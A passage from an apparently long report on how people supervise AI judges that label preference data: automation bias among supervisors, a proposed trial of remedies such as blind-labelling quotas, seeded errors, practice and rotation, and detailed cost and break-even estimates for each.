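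Hiding the AI's verdict may matter most when supervisors judge taste, because they have no facts to check its suggestion against. This is a guess, since the experiment by Beck and colleagues used emissions tables, where the figures had right answers. On safety, hiding the verdict should help supervisors catch breaches they would recognise on reading the answer, but not a dangerous chemical step that only a chemist would notice.

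Seeding errors to test supervisors requires knowing the right answer. The answer is clear for a false date or a label that favours instructions for making a poison, but not for borderline requests or most questions of style. A developer could seed only those matters of taste on which nearly everyone in a large panel agreed, but these are the easiest pairs to judge, so supervisors' scores would overstate their skill.

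How often to rotate people depends more on the length of the texts than on the kind of judgement. Singh and colleagues' annotators took 24 to 36 minutes over a single conversation, so an airport's 20-minute limit would interrupt them before they finished. Moving people between jobs seems most useful for judgements of safety and taste, where one adjudicator's habits could otherwise become the team's standard.

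### A trial that would settle the matter

A convincing trial would need working supervisors and several months. In its first part, 48 supervisors could review routine labels from the same AI judge for six months, with the same number of items each day so that differences in workload don't affect the results. Software would randomly assign three people to each of the 16 possible combinations of four remedies (practice, blocks of blind labelling, seeded errors with feedback, and rotation). Each remedy could then be tested by comparing the 24 people who get it with the 24 who don't, provided that the remedies don't strongly change one another's effects.

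The main outcome would be how many hidden errors each supervisor catches. These would be mistakes the judge really made, which adjudicators have settled before the trial starts. Dietz cites research in which annotators changed their standards as they worked, so settling the answers later would be risky. The software would show everyone two hidden errors a day without any feedback, because more would turn the measurement into a form of seeding. In a month of 20 working days, each supervisor would see 40. If the average hit rate is about 65% and supervisors' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their monthly scores is

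√(0.10² + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.125

or 12.5 points. With 24 people on each side, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the last month. A five-point difference would take about four times as many people. The trial should count false alarms too, since a remedy could raise the hit rate merely by making supervisors object more.

To separate skill from attention, all 48 would also label fresh adjudicated pairs by hand at the start, after three months and at the end. Someone would have to make sure they don't use AI for this. In the first pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The problem disappeared only when the researchers moved to a platform that allowed screen recording.

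Asking supervisors how hard they are working would not be enough. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, AI assistance made people 11% slower on a reaction-time test of mental workload but did not significantly change their own ratings of it. The crossover design that Budzyń and colleagues recommend would suit the blocks of blind labelling, whose effect may fade quickly. It suits practice less well, because people would carry the skill into the period without practice.

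Better checking of routine items directly changes too few labels to noticeably improve the resulting model. If a remedy raised the hit rate from 60% to 70%, supervisors who check 2,000 routine items would catch four more errors among 100,000 labels. No test of the finished model could detect that difference. Any real benefit to the model would have to come from changes the developer makes after learning more about the judge.

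The second part would therefore compare whole teams. Eight teams of ten would each get a copy of the same judge, with the same narrow fault planted in it, and could rewrite its principles after every round. Four teams, chosen at random, would use the random quota and whichever remedies did best in the first part, while the other four would review only disputed items. After six months, the developer would train a language model on each team's labels. Outsiders who don't know which model came from which team would then compare the models' answers, using separate prompts for facts, safety and taste.

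The number of teams matters more here than the number of answers compared. With three teams on each side, every team on one side would do better than every team on the other by chance one time in ten. With four on each side, this would happen about one time in 35. The trial would also record how many teams found the planted fault, which is the most direct test of the quota.

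## What each remedy costs and what it buys

Until someone runs that trial, a developer has to choose remedies without knowing how well they work, but can at least estimate what each one costs and how large its benefit would have to be to justify the money.

### The price of a label

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10 in 2026, and an AI label less than $0.01. The human price depends mainly on who does the work and how long it takes.

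AI trainers earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, and the top tenth earned $100 or more, according to *AI Trainer Salary*, a page from Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's job adverts offered from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Customers pay more than the workers receive, because only 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Sacra also reports that Mercor's experts earn over $85 an hour on average. If contractors receive 65% and other suppliers take a similar cut, a developer pays about $48 an hour for an average AI trainer and about $131 for an average expert. Oncologists can cost up to $500, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

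The time per label varies as well. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per preference judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to deliberately hard questions.

| Cost of one label | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer ($48 an hour) | $0.80 | $2.40 | $5.60 |
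| Average expert ($131 an hour) | $2.20 | $6.50 | $15 |
| Oncologist ($500 an hour) | $8 | $25 | $58 |

Asking annotators for reasons can add a lot of time or very little. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, spoken explanations raised the total time to about six minutes per item. But when annotators of the long answers also marked good and bad passages and ticked their reasons, they took only 9% longer, probably because careful reading already took most of the time. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) budgeted for six pairs of code an hour with reasons, at about €15 an hour, or €2.50 a pair.

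Some teams pay much less. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for the Skywork data, though some of these researchers labelled pairs without pay. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labels for hate speech in short TikTok comments cost $0.083 each. A low price can leave out the cost of discarded answers. Crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cost $0.41 per example, but the researchers kept only some workers' answers, so each usable example cost $0.93.

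Labeling without AI tools can also mean more rechecking. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel objective pairs without AI tools, the new labels matched the reference labels only 81% of the time. The reference labels came from people who could use AI tools, so they may not be a neutral standard. But if supervisors erred on 19% of items, a 2,000-item quota would produce about 405 disagreements to recheck, compared with 232 at the 10% error rate assumed earlier.

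The AI price also has exceptions. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) assumes about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per example. It estimates that a label costs at most $0.0025 with a model that researchers run themselves and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Labelling 100,000 comparisons would cost under $1,000 at Lambert's price but about $36,000 at the GPT-5.2 Pro price.

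### The bill for one round

The table lists what each remedy costs for the example pipeline, in which ten supervisors work in two-day rounds. The low column is based on $1 a label or $48 an hour, and the high column on $10 a label or $131 an hour.

| Remedy | Extra work per round | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quota | 2,000 blind labels | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| | Rechecking 232 disagreements | $232 | $2,320 |
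| Seeded errors | Reviewing 178 items | $178 | $1,780 |
| | Making them, at 3 minutes each | $427 | $1,166 |
| | Rechecking 86 more false alarms | $86 | $860 |
| Regular practice | 8 hours | $384 | $1,048 |
| Adaptive rule | 38 minutes per supervisor lost to switching, 6.3 hours in all | $304 | $830 |
| Hidden verdicts on 1,500 disputed items | 1 more minute each, 25 hours | $1,200 | $3,275 |
| Rotation of jobs | 3 hours of briefings | $144 | $393 |

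The practice figure is based on two hours a week for each supervisor, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The extra minute for hidden verdicts and the half-hour briefings, each for two people, are guesses.

The quota is by far the most expensive remedy. It costs $50 to $500 per error if supervisors find all 40, and $62 to $620 if they find 36 and someone rechecks the disagreements. Labels on disputed items are wrong 30% of the time, so they cost only about $3 to $33 per error before any rechecking.

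Supervisors' time on the 178 items costs little, but making the errors and rechecking false alarms brings the total cost of seeding to between $690 and $3,800. In the earlier example, seeding led supervisors to catch eight more real errors, at a cost of about $86 to $476 each.

### Costs without a price

Handing work back to people gives up the AI's speed. Annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples. At that pace, ten people working eight hours a day would take 12 to 25 days to label the 100,000 comparisons in one round, so a developer can hand back only a small share.

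A developer can't always buy more human labour quickly. Lambert reports that buyers must book maths and coding labels weeks ahead. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver labels over six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard more of the early batches. By the time the labels arrive, the model may have changed, and its old answers may be less useful for training. A permanent team avoids the queue, but the developer has to pay it in quiet weeks too.

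With a quota, the developer must also decide whether to hold training until the results are in. Waiting makes every round longer, but without it the developer may discover a fault after the model has learned it. Waiting makes the most sense after a change to the judge, when the risk of a new fault is highest.

False alarms can wear down the adjudicators who settle them. In the quota example, the judge is right in about five out of six disagreements, and an adjudicator who notices this may start siding with it automatically. Hiding which label came from the judge prevents this. Lost trust is harder to repair. If seeded errors or published scores drive away an experienced supervisor, the developer loses far more than the few hundred dollars the test cost.

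### Why cost per error undervalues the quota

The quota's cost per error found rises as the judge improves, so a high cost can be a good sign. If the judge's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, supervisors would find about four errors in 2,000 items, at $500 to $5,000 each.

The developer is paying to learn about the 98,000 items that nobody reads. The 2,000 labels measure the judge's error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and the errors show how it fails. If the developer used those examples to rewrite a principle, and the new wording removed half of the judge's routine errors, the next round would contain about 1,000 fewer wrong labels. The quota and its rechecks cost $2,232 to $22,320, or about $2 to $22 per wrong label avoided in that round, and later rounds would also have fewer wrong labels.

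Testing for a specific fault costs less, but a developer has to suspect the fault first. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people compared 30 pairs in which one answer used markdown (formatting such as headings and bullet points) and the other was plain prose. Four of five AI judges chose the markdown answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. At $1 to $10 a label, one person's labels for all 30 pairs would cost $30 to $300. The smallest gap is only about five pairs, so confirming a gap that size would take a larger test.

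Adding AI judges is cheaper than adding people, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that shared errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. The usual formula is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Running all ten would cost up to $10,000 per round, and if all ten favoured markdown, their agreement would only make the mistake look more certain.

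### When a hidden fault justifies the cost

The quota is worth its price if a hidden fault is likely enough and expensive enough. Suppose a new fault affects 1% of routine items and would otherwise stay hidden until after training. With 500 random labels, the chance of seeing at least three examples is about 0.88, if supervisors recognise them all. Including about 58 rechecks, the quota costs $558 at $1 a label and $5,580 at $10. It breaks even when

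chance of such a fault per round = cost of quota / (0.88 × loss avoided)

Lambert's figures for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, help estimate the loss. One preference-training job took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs. Reinforcement learning then took about five days, and the team later ran it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The table assumes 224 GPUs for all the reinforcement learning and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

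| What the developer has to redo | Loss | Break-even chance at $1 a label | Break-even chance at $10 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training and 5 days of reinforcement learning | $56,000 | 1.1% | 11% |
| Preference training and all 26 days | $282,000 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| The same, plus a $500,000 set of human labels on the faulty model's answers | $782,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The quota pays for itself if it saves one short rerun in about 90 rounds at $1 a label, or one in about nine rounds at $10 a label. A stable judge seems unlikely to go wrong as often as once in nine rounds, though there appear to be no published figures on how often judges develop such faults. The markdown result suggests that large biases are common enough to justify the quota's cost for any new judge. The table also leaves out harm to users, which could easily exceed the computing bill.

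Practice and adaptive automation mainly take time that supervisors could spend on disputed items. If supervisors now catch 70% of the wrong verdicts among those items and weekly practice takes 5% of their time, they would have to catch about 74% to correct as many labels as before. The adaptive rule applies only on the first day of each round, when its 19 switches take 38 minutes of each supervisor's seven hours, or 9%, so they would have to catch at least 77% that day. Blocks twice as long would cut the lost time to about 4% of that day and the required share to about 73%. A two-hour practice session once a month takes little more than 1% of working time and would need to raise the share caught by less than one percentage point. Gains of this size are plausible but unproven. This calculation leaves out the independent evidence that hidden verdicts provide.

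Seeding to raise the hit rate makes sense only where one missed error costs more than about $86 to $476. A single wrong label among 100,000 rarely does that much harm, but one in a small safety test might. The three hours of briefings for rotation are justified even where faults are not expensive. The bigger concern with rotation is that less experienced people might make wrong decisions.

### Work that serves two purposes

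Blind labels made for practice can also count toward the quota. If ten people each practice for two hours a week, their 20 hours are enough for 400 labels at three minutes each, but only about 170 at seven minutes each.

Routine items are mostly easy, so a good practice session also needs difficult pairs. Supervisors could spend 90 minutes on 300 random items and the last half-hour on 100 difficult pairs with settled answers. Only the random items belong in the estimate of the judge's error rate. Once someone has rechecked the disagreements, the results can serve as feedback, and the confirmed errors can become seeded items later.

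Epping and colleagues used one set of known-answer images for feedback, scoring and recalibration. Because the set was large, every 100 new labels required 150 judgements, and a developer who copied this design would increase labour costs by 50%.

Seeding errors can interfere with random sampling. If 178 seeded errors got into a random sample of 2,000 items, the sample would contain 218 wrong labels among 2,178, and the apparent error rate would be 10% instead of 2%. Blind labelling largely avoids this because supervisors see no verdict that could be falsified. The developer should therefore seed only items that supervisors review with the verdict on screen.

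A practice burst full of wrong verdicts just before a seeded test would also inflate the hit rate, because it would temporarily raise suspicion. The software should keep the two apart so that the developer doesn't mistake the inflated rate for ordinary performance.

### A small budget and a large one

Liu and colleagues are unusual in publishing a sample budget for combining human and AI labels. With $50,000, they suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each, followed by several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The first two items use up the whole $50,000, leaving nothing for the filtered pairs. The budget also includes no money for a random test of the AI judge's confident verdicts, which is a more important omission for a developer who wants to check the judge.

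The following budgets cover only human checking for one round of 100,000 comparisons. They assume that each ordinary label or recheck takes three minutes and costs $2.40, and that there are 5,000 disputed items, of which 30% are wrong. The small budget buys about 50 hours of work. The large one requires a team of around 30.

| Spending per round | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random routine items, labelled blind | 400 ($960) | 2,000 ($4,800) |
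| Disputed items | 430 ($1,032) | 5,000 ($12,000) |
| Rechecks | 166 ($398) | 1,632 ($3,917) |
| Audits of accepted verdicts | None | 300 ($720) |
| Seeded errors, including making them | None | 50 ($240) |
| Monthly practice on difficult pairs | None | $275 |
| Rotation briefings | None | $144 |
| Expert labels on technical items | None | 120 ($1,834) |
| Total | $2,390 | $23,930 |

If supervisors catch 70% of the wrong verdicts on disputed items, they correct about 90 labels with the small budget and about 1,050 with the large one. With the small budget, nearly every dollar spent on another remedy reduces the number of disputed items they can review. The quota is still worth funding because it is the only check on routine items, and its blind labels also give supervisors some practice. If conditions stay stable, five rounds of the quota add up to a sample of 2,000.

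The large budget pays for a review of every disputed item. After that, reviewers have to look for errors among routine items, where finding each one costs about $120. Further review is then a much weaker alternative to practice, seeded tests and expert labels, so the developer can reasonably buy all three.

Xu and colleagues' method has people label 6% of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, which is about 9,700 labels, or $9,700 at $1 each. Adding 500 random items to check the labels that the method accepts as correct would raise that bill by only about 5%.

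Some changes in the assumptions would reverse these priorities:

- If the developer can't or won't change the judge, the quota loses most of its value and disputed items should get nearly all the money.
- If disputed items are wrong only slightly more often than routine ones, there is little reason to favour them, and the quota should grow.
- If supervisors catch only 40% of wrong verdicts, weekly practice needs to raise that by just two percentage points to pay for itself. Practice could then deserve money even in the small budget.
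- If objections from supervisors are the only human check, seeded tests become a priority, because the developer otherwise can't tell a good judge from an inattentive team.
- If each label takes an expert seven minutes, the small budget buys only about 150 labels in total. The developer might do better to test a few suspected faults and save the random quota for changes to the judge.
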